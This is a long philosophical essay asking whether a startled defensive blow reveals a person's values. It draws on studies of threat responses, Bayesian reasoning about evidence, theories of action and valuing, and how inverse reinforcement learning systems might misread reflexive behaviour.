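# Whether a reflex such as a defensive strike is evidence of a person's values

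## The defensive strike as a test case

People commonly infer what others care about from what they do. A shopper who pays extra for free-range eggs probably cares about hens. This inference assumes that the person chose the action for reasons and could have chosen differently. But people also blink, flinch, freeze and occasionally hit out before they have decided anything. Philosophers, neuroscientists, courts and, more recently, designers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all had to consider what such movements reveal about the person who makes them. A defensive strike is a useful test case because it is nearly as sudden as a flinch but resembles a deliberate act and can injure someone.

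Suppose someone grabs a man from behind in a dark corridor. The man turns and hits, then finds that he has hit a friend. What does the blow show about his values, meaning the things he cares about and would count as reasons? One answer is that it shows nothing about them, any more than a sneeze would. Another is that he values his own safety, since the movement would have protected him from an attacker. The least flattering answer is that the blow shows something about his attitude to other people. Perhaps he is readier than most to hurt someone before looking, or perhaps he resents this friend.

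Cases like the corridor one happen in haunted houses every autumn. In KSL's *Behind the scenes*, a local news report from Utah, a haunted house operator explained that some customers throw a hand back when an actor scares them from behind. He had been hit this way many times and trained his actors to back away at once. The television station CW Nashville reported that a startled visitor had punched an actress in the stomach. He apologised immediately, and she did not regard the punch as deliberate. Her judgement seems reasonable, but it is not easy to explain why.

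### Four kinds of behaviour

People would ordinarily call a defensive strike a reflex, but psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a fast, largely innate response that a stimulus triggers and that usually grows with the strength of the stimulus. Examples include blinking when an insect flies close to the eye and the startle, a whole-body flinch at a loud bang. A louder bang causes a bigger flinch.

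Like a reflex, a fixed reaction pattern is innate and triggered by a stimulus, but it starts more slowly, coordinates more of the body and depends less on the intensity of the stimulus. Freezing is one example, as when a pedestrian stands rigid in the road while a car bears down on her. Flight and defensive fighting are others.

A habit, by contrast, is a response that a person learned because it once had a useful result. A familiar setting now triggers it even when she no longer wants that result. A commuter who sets out for the beach on her day off but takes the turn to the office has acted from habit.

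Goal-directed action depends on what the person expects the action to achieve and how much he wants that outcome now. A man who crosses a dark street to avoid a threatening group ahead is acting this way. If he recognised them as his cousins, he would not cross. Neuroscientists who study defence divide it into six kinds, but these four are enough to classify a defensive strike.

In the corridor case, only the flinch at the moment of contact is strictly a reflex. The turn and the swing take longer and need more coordination, so they look like defensive fighting, a fixed reaction pattern. The closeness of the threat also supports this reading. *The ecology of human fear*, a review of research on how people and other animals respond to threat, describes a proposal that threats at very short range provoke explosive attack while those at intermediate range provoke freezing, and a hand on the body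 is as close as a threat can get. But a trained boxer might throw the same punch from habit, and a man who had heard footsteps and decided to hit whoever was behind him would throw it as a goal-directed action. An observer who saw only the movement could not tell which of the three it was.

### When an observation counts as evidence

To judge whether the blow is evidence that the man holds a value, an observer compares how probable the blow would be if the man held it with how probable it would be if he did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the view that the man holds the value, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. The observer should then multiply the prior odds that the man holds the value by this ratio to get the new odds.

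Suppose nine in ten people would strike in the corridor, whatever they value. The probability of a strike is then 0.9 whether or not a man prizes his safety unusually highly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who began with odds of one to three that the man prizes his safety unusually highly should keep those odds after watching him hit his friend.

Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* applies the same reasoning to machines that learn what people want. In its example, a machine tries to infer the preferences of a person called Alice from the current state of her surroundings. An intact vase is informative because vases tend to break unless someone takes care around them. Dust on the vase tells the machine little about her preferences, because it gathers without any effort from Alice and would be there under most hypotheses about what she wants. Likewise, if a defensive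 strike would occur under almost any set of values, it is weak evidence of the values a particular person holds.

Nine in ten is only an illustration, though, and the available studies give no reason to treat it as a measurement. Harrison, Ahn and Adolphs (2015), in *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios*, asked 85 adults in the United States how they would first respond to 29 threatening situations. In one, a person leaving an empty campus building alone late at night feels a hand grab their arm. Men chose attacking or struggling as often as checking what the threat was, and these were their two most common answers. Women most often chose to yell or scream, and attacking came third. Shuhama, Del-Ben and colleagues (2008), in *Defensive responses to threat scenarios in Brazilians reproduce the pattern of Hawaiian*, gave nearly the same scenario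 to 248 medical students in Brazil. Overall, the students' most common first choice was to investigate whether the danger was real.

People gave these answers with time to think, and what they imagine doing may not match what they would do in a real attack. Williams and Hebl (2005), in *Warding Off the Attacker*, found that male and female students predicted almost equally fast and aggressive responses to an attack by a stranger. In a simulated attack, however, the men defended themselves more effectively than the women. This mismatch concerns how well people fight rather than whether they hit at all, but it is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. A virtual-reality experiment, *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, comes somewhat closer to measuring behaviour. Its participants fought about twice as often as they fled, though the design of the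 task may account for the difference.

A strike is evidence that a person holds a value only if people who hold that value strike at a different rate from people who do not. A very common response can therefore be only weak evidence of a value that many people lack. If nine in ten people strike and half of all people hold the value, then even if everyone who holds it strikes, eight in ten of the others must strike too, and the ratio of the two rates cannot exceed 1.25. A less common response can be stronger evidence, but it need not be. If half of all people would strike, and they have the same values as the half who would not, the ratio is still 1.

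People who respond differently may differ in more than their values. Shuhama and colleagues also measured symptoms of stress. In the grabbing scene, students without such symptoms more often chose to check whether the threat was real, while the stressed students spread their answers over more urgent responses such as attacking and yelling. Given these results, a blow would be some evidence that a person is under stress. An observer who took it as evidence of aggressive values may be mistaking the effect of temporary stress for character.

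### How the startle explains the blow away

An effect with two possible causes is some evidence for each. Learning that one cause was present and was enough to produce the effect weakens the evidence for the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, wet grass suggests rain, but less strongly once you learn that the sprinkler was on.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this for the blow. Suppose a thousand men each meet an acquaintance. A hundred of the men are hostile towards people in general, and a hundred are grabbed by surprise. Hostility and grabbing are unrelated, so ten men are both hostile and grabbed. Nine in ten of the grabbed men hit the acquaintance, whether or not they are hostile. Three in ten of the hostile men who are not grabbed also hit, and nobody else does. The grabbed men therefore strike 90 blows, 9 of them by hostile men, and the 90 hostile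 men who are not grabbed strike another 27. Hostile men strike 36 of the 117 blows, or 31 per cent, so an observer who hears only that a man hit someone should raise the probability that he is hostile from 10 per cent to 31. If the observer then learns that the man was grabbed, only the 90 blows that followed grabs are relevant. Hostile men struck 9 of those, so the probability returns to 10 per cent.

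The explanation removes all the evidence of hostility only because the example assumes that a grab is equally likely to draw a blow from hostile and peaceable men. If hostile men struck 99 times in 100 and peaceable men 89, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the blow could still be slight evidence of the man's general attitude to people. It is even weaker evidence that he resents this particular friend, because he did not know whose hand it was, and his feelings about its owner could hardly have made the blow more likely.

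What the man does after the strike can be more informative than the strike itself. If he sees his friend's face and hits him again, the startle doesn't explain the second blow. An immediate apology, like the haunted-house visitor's, counts in his favour, but only modestly, because many people would apologise out of embarrassment alone.

A mistake, like a startle, can explain why a person's behaviour does not match their values, but mistaken behaviour can still be a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to think he picked the can by mistake. Ben still chose the can, and his choice is evidence that he wants tuna. The man in the corridor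 is like Ben if he believed an attacker had hold of him and hit out to get free. The blow then shows what he wanted to do to an attacker, and his false belief explains why he hit his friend. If the grab set off the blow before he had formed any belief about who was there, he made no choice for an observer to interpret.

### Expression, evidence and shared interests

Whether the blow expresses a value is a separate question from whether an observer can learn about a value from it. The blow expresses a value if the man's caring about something produced the movement and guided it. A reaction can be evidence of a value without expressing it in this sense. For example, someone who blushes whenever a certain colleague's name comes up has probably revealed that the colleague matters to him, even though he did not blush for a reason, might wish he had not, and may not endorse the feeling. The blush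 is evidence as long as people with such feelings blush at the name more often than people without them.

A discussion of the online essay *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* includes the example of a sadist who feels good when he hurts people, but does not endorse hurting them and avoids doing it. His pleasure is a good sign that something in him responds to cruelty. Accounts of valuing differ on whether a value requires endorsement, so they also differ on whether his pleasure shows that he values cruelty.

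An act can also express a value without being evidence about the person. Everyone who walks out of a burning theatre does so because they care about staying alive, and each departure expresses that concern, but an observer at the door learns nothing about how one member of the audience differs from the next. Showing that the corridor blow was involuntary, or that it served the man's safety, would therefore not by itself settle whether it is informative about him.

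The blow does not show that the man values his own safety any differently from other people, because everyone has the same response. He very probably does value his safety, as nearly all human beings do, but the observer knew that before he moved. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met. He is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things he has good reason to think the cousin values, such as health and an unharmed body.

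A universal defensive response can at most be evidence of interests that all people share, and even then the evidence is limited. Human bodies protect themselves when something grabs them, but it takes a further argument to show what people care about.

### What a learning system has to decide

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods by which a computer program infers what an agent wants from how the agent behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the program is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. As de Font-Reaulx notes, these methods assume that people act effectively to get what they want. That assumption may be accurate enough for a driver choosing a route home, but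 it may be badly wrong for a man hitting out at a hand in the dark. A program that applied it to him anyway could infer that he places a positive value on hitting his friend.

A designer can relax the assumption but still needs one. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) summarises a formal result that nobody can learn an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. Human observers also seem to make assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes experiments in which people watched an agent go to a doughnut shop more often than elsewhere. They allowed for flaws in the agent's planning rather than simply concluding that it valued doughnuts most.

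The decision has become more pressing as researchers have built programs that learn from more kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe how the sources have expanded from demonstrations of a task to comparisons between options, and then to what a person reveals by pushing a robot away or switching it off. A push can be a deliberate correction or a startled reaction to a machine's touch from behind. A program that treats a startled push as a correction may learn to avoid a task that the person wanted done. If it ignores every sudden push, it may never learn that the person dislikes being touched without warning. A recording of the arm's movement may not show which kind of push it was, so the designer has to give the program a way to decide which movements count as choices.

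## Philosophical accounts of action and of valuing

A designer who wants a program to tell choices from other movements needs a distinction that philosophers have worked on for decades. Some ask whether the man in the corridor acted at all or the blow merely happened to him. Others ask which of a person's impulses are his own in the sense that they show what he values. These questions need separate answers, because a man can hit someone on purpose and see nothing good in it.

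Three men each feel a hand land on them, punch whoever it belongs to, and find that they have hit a friend. Their punches would look alike on a recording. The first man has never been in a fight and swings by innate reflex as soon as he feels the hand. The second has practised for years how to break a hold and punch, and he does what he has practised. The third is not frightened by the hand, but he is still furious about an insult from earlier in the evening, and the hand is one provocation too many.

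### Acting for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know he was doing the thing, or if the movement was involuntary. Anscombe saw that she could not simply rely on the word "involuntary", because what makes a movement involuntary is part of what needs explaining, a problem that courts also face when they test for voluntariness.

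One of Anscombe's examples is close to the corridor case. A man knocks a cup off a table, and when someone asks why, he says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer gives a cause rather than a reason, since he was not trying to achieve anything. Anscombe called this mental causality. The man knows what made him jump without observing himself, whereas he might need a doctor to tell him what upset his stomach. She contrasted his jump with the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. The sleeper knows without looking that his body moved, but he does not know the cause in this way.

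The innate blow is like the knocked cup. If the friend asks "Why did you hit me?", the startled man can only say that the hand made him jump, and his explanation ends there. If he had hit out to escape, he could have said so, and the friend could have gone on asking why. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such a chain of questions, in which a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumps because he is refilling the house supply. Similarly, a man might swing his arm to hit an attacker, and hit the attacker to get loose.

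A man who hits someone in anger and one who does so because he was startled may both explain the punch by saying "because you grabbed me", but mean different things. Anscombe distinguished mental causes from backward-looking motives such as revenge, which involve ideas of good and harm. If the angry man regards the grab as a wrong and the punch as revenge for it, he hit intentionally. A trained fighter might say that he had no particular reason, or that he doesn't know why he did it. Anscombe counted both as proper answers to her question "Why?", so neither would show that the punch was unintentional.

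None of the three hit his friend intentionally, even if he hit someone intentionally. Anscombe pointed out that one action has many descriptions and that a person may know what he is doing under some of them and not others. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank. The angry man knew he was hitting the person who had hold of him, but not that this person was his friend.

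A sceptic will say that people explain their actions afterwards and may choose the most flattering explanation. Anscombe's discussion provides a partial check on such explanations, because a person cannot do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it will fail to do so. If the trained fighter knows that a punch is useless against a particular hold and throws it anyway, he is not throwing it in order to break the hold, whatever he says later. The check will not settle every case, because causes and reasons are not always distinct. Anscombe's example is a man who puts something down because somebody told him to. It is just as hard to say whether a trainer's shout of "Now!" is the cause of a fighter's punch or his reason for it.

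The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought the difference lay in what causes the movement. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) explains this account before arguing against it. For Davidson, a person acts intentionally under some description only if a pro attitude and a belief together cause the action. A pro attitude is a desire, a moral view or any other favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. For instance, someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Beliefs and desires can last for years, so Davidson took the immediate cause to be the onset of one of them, such as her noticing that the room is dark.

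The angry man's punch easily fits this account, because he wants to hurt whoever has touched him and believes that a punch will do it. The innate blow does not fit if the grab set it off before the man had any belief about what hitting would achieve. The trained fighter's punch fits if his knowledge of what the punch is for helped to cause it on this occasion, but not if years of practice had made that knowledge unnecessary.

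A suitable belief and desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson himself raised this problem with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a startled blow could easily result from one. A man might notice the hand on him, want to be free and think of hitting, and the thought might alarm him so much that his arm flies out.

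Defenders of Davidson's approach have added conditions to exclude such cases. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require that a plan in the person's intention suitably guide his action. Di Nucci replies that the cases trouble us because the climber has lost control, and that a theory about prior causes leaves out control. He grants that this intuition alone does not refute the theory, since defenders may find another way to explain the intuition. Davidson's original version has also lost support for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, and that they help to start and guide an action.

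If so, it matters whether the man formed an intention at all. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, uses descriptions of how different kinds of behaviour feel to the person to arrange them on a scale, from automatic and even unconscious bodily movements to elaborate decisions. For her, action proper begins where the person uses their power to form an intention. The innate blow falls below that point, and the angry blow falls above it if the man meant to hit, however briefly. The trained fighter is a harder case for her criterion, because he may have formed no intention and yet would probably insist that the punch was his.

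### Control over the movement

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, argued in *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978) that actions may well have causes but need no particular kind of causal history. Whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it as it happens. He contrasted action with the widening of the pupils as light fades. This movement serves a purpose, and a mechanism in the body controls its course, but the person does not guide it.

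A person can guide a movement without interfering in it. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is content with the speed and direction and touches nothing. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in.

On this account, whether each blow in the corridor is an action depends on what the man could have done once his arm was moving. Suppose he glimpses his friend's face when his fist is halfway there. The trained fighter may be able to pull the punch, as he has done many times in sparring. If so, he is like the driver, and the punch is his action even though he never decided to throw it. The angry man can probably also stop, though he may not want to. If the untrained man could not stop his arm, the blow is no more his action than the widening of his pupils. A blow could also begin as a mere movement and become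 an action partway through, if the man becomes able to stop it and lets it land.

Guidance therefore explains the trained punch better than a search for reasons does, but Frankfurt still has to explain the difference between a person guiding a movement and a mechanism inside him guiding it. Something in the startled man's body steers his fist towards its target, and the theory must say why this does not count as the man steering it. Di Nucci suggests that the person's ability to intervene, correct and inhibit could be explained as a set of dispositions, without any mysterious inner agent. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review, finds existing versions of the theory unsatisfactory and argues that Anscombe's approach can already accommodate automatic and habitual actions.

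In a paper for the online conference Minds Online, Buehler tries to ground the distinction in the science of attention. In one example, a macaque searching bushes for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. Then a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention, and this shift is passive. The comparison with the corridor is promising, since the hand captures the man's attention in much the same way. But the example concerns the shift of attention, and the man might still guide what his arm does next.

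This kind of control does not require sophisticated thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt treated the purposeful behaviour of animals, such as a spider walking across a table, as a low-level form of activity. Davidson's followers could answer that the spider has intentions. *Mind and Reality*, a set of university lectures, asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack them and directs students to research on spider cognition. Whichever side is right, controlling a movement is not evidence of approving of it, whether the movement is a spider's walk or a man's punch.

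The word "do" is part of the difficulty, because in a minimal sense it covers even coughing, sneezing and blinking, though the person is usually passive throughout. The same is true of an innate defensive blow. Hyman argues in *Three Fallacies about Action* that philosophers have wrongly equated the division between active and passive with that between voluntary and not voluntary. If he is right, showing that a man struck a blow, or even that he was active in striking it, does not show that he struck it voluntarily.

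### Acts without a purpose

Some behaviour is plainly a person's own even though he has no purpose in it. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), called such behaviour sub-intentional acts. For example, a man may notice that he has been moving his tongue around in his mouth. He had no reason for moving it and did not know that he was, so Anscombe's question does not apply. Yet he was moving it himself, unlike in a spasm, and he can stop once he notices.

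A critic can reply that the tongue movement merely happens until the person notices it, but must then explain why noticing it does not feel like discovering a twitch. The critic can instead reply that a faint desire caused the movement, but this posits a desire for which there may be no other evidence. Sub-intentional acts show that a movement can lack a reason without being something that merely happened. The innate blow also lacks a reason, but it differs from the tongue movement because the man could not have stopped it even if he had noticed it in time, assuming that the swing really was too fast for him.

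In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse described a different sort of case, in which a person acts from anger. A woman in a wave of hatred gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her rival. She does it intentionally, but she does not believe that it will hurt the rival or achieve anything else, so it is hard to find a belief to complete Davidson's pair. Hursthouse concluded that people do some things simply because they are in the grip of an emotion. Di Nucci lists arational, habitual and automatic actions among the challenges to the claim that every action needs the causes Davidson described.

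Davidson's defenders answer that the woman wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believes that moving her nails in this way will do it. That completes the pair of desire and belief, but it doesn't explain why she wants to gouge them out, which most needed explaining. She wants to because of her hatred, which an observer learns about from what she does to the photograph. An angry punch may be arational in the same way. The man hits because he is furious, and he need not think that hitting will free him or teach anyone a lesson. The punch is good evidence of his fury but poor evidence that he hates his friend, since the insult had made him angry before the friend arrived.

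### Wanting to hit without valuing it

Much of the philosophy of the last fifty years gives reasons not to conclude that the angry man values hurting people just because he hit someone on purpose. This work is mostly about freedom and responsibility rather than evidence, but it bears on what an observer may infer.

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), is about the wants people have about their own wants. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves him to act. He imagined two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug, he acts against the desire he has sided with. The other takes no view about which of his desires should win. Frankfurt called the second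 addict a wanton. He thought that all animals and very young children are wantons, and that adults sometimes act like them.

By this standard, a punch's relation to the person who throws it depends on how he regards the impulse behind it. A retired boxer who is ashamed of his quick fists and has tried for years to get rid of the impulse resembles the unwilling addict. If he is proud of them, he has made the impulse his own. The angry man may endorse his temper, reject it, or never have thought about it. The innate blow happens too fast for the man to form a view about the impulse, if there was a desire behind it at all. At most, he has a standing wish, formed on calmer days, not to be the kind of person who hits before looking.

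In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why these higher-order wants should have any special authority, since a second-order volition is just another desire. A person might care as little about which of his second-order desires prevails as the wanton does about which of his cravings prevails, and adding third-order desires would only repeat the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson found this reply arbitrary and argued that the commitment, rather than any higher-order desire, would then give the chosen desire its authority. Frankfurt later proposed, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), that the series ends when the person is satisfied with his desire and has no tendency to change it. This avoids an endless series, but a man who has grown used to his temper may be satisfied with it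 in this sense without thinking well of it.

Watson instead distinguished between desiring something and valuing it. His example is a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing in favour of injuring his opponent, not even a reason that other considerations outweigh. Watson puts this in terms of decision theory, in which an agent assigns numbers to outcomes before calculating what to do. The player wants to injure his opponent but does not assign that outcome even a small positive number.

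For Watson, a person's values are roughly the ends and principles they would put forward, when calm and honest, as making for a good and defensible life. Emotions can move people independently of these values. Anger and fear consist partly in spontaneous inclinations to attack or flee, which do not depend on a judgement that attacking or fleeing would be good. If the squash player had swung the racquet, he would have acted intentionally and against his values. The same holds for the angry man in the corridor if he thinks, when calm, that nobody should be hurt for touching a stranger's shoulder. He might not think so while angry because, as Watson notes, a desire can make its object seem worth pursuing for only as long as the desire lasts. Anyone who asks the angry man about his values should therefore wait until he has calmed down.

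Training does not turn an impulse into a value either. Watson describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce even though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson says that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not yet valuing it. A fighter trained to answer every grab with a punch may likewise keep the impulse long after he has lost any use for it. The innate blow is even easier to separate from the man's values, because it does not depend on what he would say in a calm moment. He may well value the safety it protects, but on Watson's account that is a fact about his considered aims, and he can strike without considering them.

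Watson concedes that valuing something is hard to distinguish from merely wanting it by behaviour alone, because a person who values something also wants it and is disposed to pursue it. A valued desire differs from an unvalued one in its source. In his example, wanting to eat may come from hunger, a concern for nourishment or the pleasure of eating. A wish to hit someone could likewise come from fear, resentment or a considered belief in self-defence. Behaviour is still relevant. If a man claims to value gentleness but nothing ever inclines him to be gentle, Watson would say that the claim is false.

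Watson and others have raised several objections to this account. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson accepts that neither his view nor Frankfurt's deals well with indoctrination, since a thoroughly conditioned citizen could act on values that someone else had instilled in him. This is a serious problem for a theory of freedom, but it matters less to an observer who only wants to know what the citizen values now. Oxford University Press's teaching page *Gary Watson* mentions another objection, that the account demands too much of people with limited powers of evaluation, such as children and people with Alzheimer's disease. They surely care about things, even if they could not set out a view of the good life. Watson can reply that he already called articulate life plans something of a fiction and asked only for longer-term aims and principles that people are willing to defend. Even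 that may be more than a small child can manage, which suggests that people can care about more than they would defend.

### Caring without endorsing

Nomy Arpaly has developed this thought furthest. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, and is ashamed that he cannot bring himself to do it. Arpaly argues that he deserves credit, because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and is responding to that, even though he would not call it a reason. His action shows that he cares about Jim, and it is a more reliable guide to his values than the principles he would state in a cool moment.

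The argument can also count against a person. A man who sincerely condemns violence might hit out in anger whenever someone poorer than himself brushes against him, but never when a rich man does. His blows would then suggest a contempt that he disowns. An innate blow suggests no such contempt if any touch would have triggered it, because the man was not responding to anything about the person who touched him. A trained blow could be evidence of his values or not. A fighter who holds back his punch for children but not for women reveals something about his values, even if he never thinks about it.

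Huck's failure to betray Jim is strong evidence of a good heart if he drew back because Jim was his friend and would suffer, but weak evidence if, as one may object, he was simply squeamish and would have drawn back from any unpleasant task. A single incident rarely shows which is true, so the argument supports inferences from a pattern of responses much better than from one punch.

Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Smith considers someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, and the person who forgot may be horrified, but the friend may still reasonably feel hurt, because what people notice and remember depends on what they judge important. Smith's test is whether it makes sense to ask the person to justify the response. We can ask someone to justify his resentment but not his headache. By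 this test, the angry man's friend can ask "What had I done to you?" and expect him to defend his attitude or apologize for it. It would be odd to ask the startled man to justify himself in this way. The trained fighter need not defend an attitude, but he may have to explain why he let such a dangerous habit develop.

Fear is a difficulty for Smith because someone may be terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless, and it seems wrong to say that he judges it dangerous. She counts as judgements both opinions that people would consciously accept and tendencies to see things as significant in some way, so the frightened man may be of two minds about the spider. This saves the view, but the more that counts as a judgement, the less clear it is why a startled blow should not count as well. Her best reply would be that fear of spiders can at least respond to thoughts about spiders, while the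 blow came before any thought about the hand.

In *Self-expression* (2016), Chandra Sripada argues that a person's deep self consists of what they care about, without tying it to judgement. He treats caring as a lasting combination of motives, feelings and evaluations. Someone who cares about her daughter is disposed to help her, to worry when she is late and to think her welfare important. On his account, an action expresses the deep self when such a care motivates it, whether or not the person approves.

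This makes the innate blow more interesting than it was for Watson, because almost everyone cares about staying safe. The question is whether that care caused the blow. One test is to imagine a man who no longer cares whether he lives. If he would strike just as fast at a hand from behind, then concern for safety did not produce the blow, although the blow served that concern. The trained blow probably owes more to caring, since few people practise self-defence for years without some concern for their safety or their skill. The angry blow may express the man's concern not to be pushed around.

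Given that last result, one could object that Sripada makes everything an expression of the self, including outbursts that the person bitterly regrets. Sripada replies that a deep self can be a mosaic of conflicting cares. A man may care about both his dignity and other people's safety, and the punch he regrets expresses his care for his dignity but conflicts with his care for their safety. This seems right about many outbursts, and it means that an observer can learn only part of what someone cares about from a single angry act.

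### Automatic responses and trained skill

Automatic behaviour often conflicts with what the person believes. *Alief and Belief* (Tamar Gendler, 2008) describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They know that it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but they tremble and want to get off. Gendler attributes this to an alief, her term for an automatic association between a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to behave in a certain way. The visitors' alief joins the sight of a long drop to fear and a readiness to retreat. In the corridor, an alief might join the touch of a hand to alarm and a swing of the arm.

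The idea helps explain why the innate blow does not show that the man believed an attacker had hold of him. It also allows for differences between people, because associations change with experience. Someone who has survived an assault may react to a hand on the shoulder far more violently than his friends do. His blow would be evidence about his past, and it would be unfair to read it as evidence of hostility. The trained fighter has deliberately built an association that other people lack. The touch may have set off an association with earlier insults in the angry man before he had thought about the hand.

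Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against Alief* (2013), doubted that alief is a distinct mental state. The visitors may simply have conflicting beliefs, or an ordinary association between heights and fear. Gendler's supporters can answer that the representation, the feeling and the behaviour occur together so reliably that it is worth giving them one name. The dispute makes little difference to an observer of the corridor, because both sides agree that something automatic can move a person against his considered opinion, and neither has shown that it is a value.

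Peter Railton thinks Gendler's examples misleadingly make automatic responses look stupid. In *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009), he argues that people could not act for reasons unless they did some things without deliberating. Deliberating is itself an action, so if every action had to follow from a deliberation, each deliberation would need another before it, and nobody would ever begin. A skilled driver or conversationalist responds well to what is happening without stopping to think, and Railton holds that this can be acting for reasons. The skill developed through experience and continues to adjust.

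Michael Brownstein extends the point to impulses that people do not endorse. In *The Implicit Mind* (2018), he describes a gallery visitor who finds herself too close to a large painting. She feels a slight tension, steps back, and keeps adjusting her position until the tension eases. She does this in response to what she sees, without making a decision. Brownstein argues that such spontaneous reactions can reflect what people care about, which makes them fair grounds for assessing a person's character.

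These accounts have most to offer on the trained blow. A good fighter's punch depends on distance, on the strength of the grip and on whether his opponent has already given up. If it also depends on who might get hurt, then concern for other people is part of his skill. Hitting his friend would then show that his concern is imperfect, or that the darkness kept it from guiding the punch. The innate blow is much less flexible, although the difference is one of degree. Anger can be skilled as well. Some people get angry quickly and accurately at real injustice, while others lose their temper at anything. The man who is still furious about an insult when he enters a dark corridor seems to belong to the second group, at least that evening.

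Critics of this approach worry that a response can be fluent and sensitive without being sensitive to reasons. A thermostat responds accurately to temperature, but nobody thinks it cares about comfort. Railton would answer that, unlike a thermostat, people adjust their skills in light of results and draw on everything else they know and want. Whether this is true of a particular response has to be checked in each case. If the fighter keeps throwing the same punch after it has injured two sparring partners and he has sincerely resolved to stop, the punch is no longer being adjusted in light of its results and is better described as a habit.

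### Evidence from movements that are not actions

The innate blow could still be evidence of what the man values even though it was not an action. Blushing is not an action either, but when a man blushes at a colleague's name, his blush is evidence that the colleague matters to him.

A trained blow can be indirect evidence of a man's values, because his values may have led him to train. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 per cent of men who value being able to fight have trained, compared with 5 per cent of other men. When someone grabs them, 80 per cent of trained men throw the practised punch, whatever they value, and 1 per cent of untrained men happen to throw one just like it. Then about 25 per cent of the men who value being able to fight would throw that punch, compared with about 5 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. The punch is therefore evidence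 of the man's values, although by Rigato's standard it may not have been an action. But if the observer already knows that the man trained, perhaps because the army made him, the punch adds no evidence, since trained men throw it equally often whether or not they value being able to fight.

A movement can be evidence of an attitude that had no part in causing it, because the two may share a cause. A violent childhood, for example, might leave a man both jumpy and distrustful of strangers. A defensive blow could then be a sign of his distrust even if the distrust did not cause it.

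The angry blow shows why the opposite inference, from action to value, also fails. The man hit intentionally. Watson notes that most emotions involve beliefs and some sort of valuation, so the man's anger probably involved some judgement about the grab. An observer can reasonably conclude that he took the hand as an affront, but the squash player's example is a reason to hesitate before concluding that he values hurting people.

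An innate defensive strike does not result from training or judgement. Finding out whether people with different values differ in how readily they strike requires measurement, not just an analysis of the word "action". Psychologists have attempted this kind of measurement by comparing people's startle responses with their racial attitudes.

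## Proposals to define human values by brain processes or by the body

To measure whether people's values affect how readily they strike, researchers first have to define what in a person counts as a value. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, also need a definition, because they have to decide where a system that learns values from people should look for them. Several researchers have based their definitions on the brain, mostly on how people learn from reward. An opposing view bases values on the rest of the body, and it gives the most support to the idea that a defensive blow reveals a value.

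### Innate programs and learned pursuit

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, starts from an old distinction in research on animal behaviour. In *(Appetitive, Consummatory) (RL, reflex)* (2024), he explains that appetitive behaviour brings an animal to its goal and consummatory behaviour follows once it is there. If a rat pup is outside the nest, its mother walks over to it, climbing over or going round any barrier. Her walk is appetitive. Byrnes is not sure whether picking up the pup is consummatory. It probably is if she always does it in the same innate way and cannot adapt when that way fails. Bristling and squeaking at an intruder is one of his clearer examples of consummatory behaviour.

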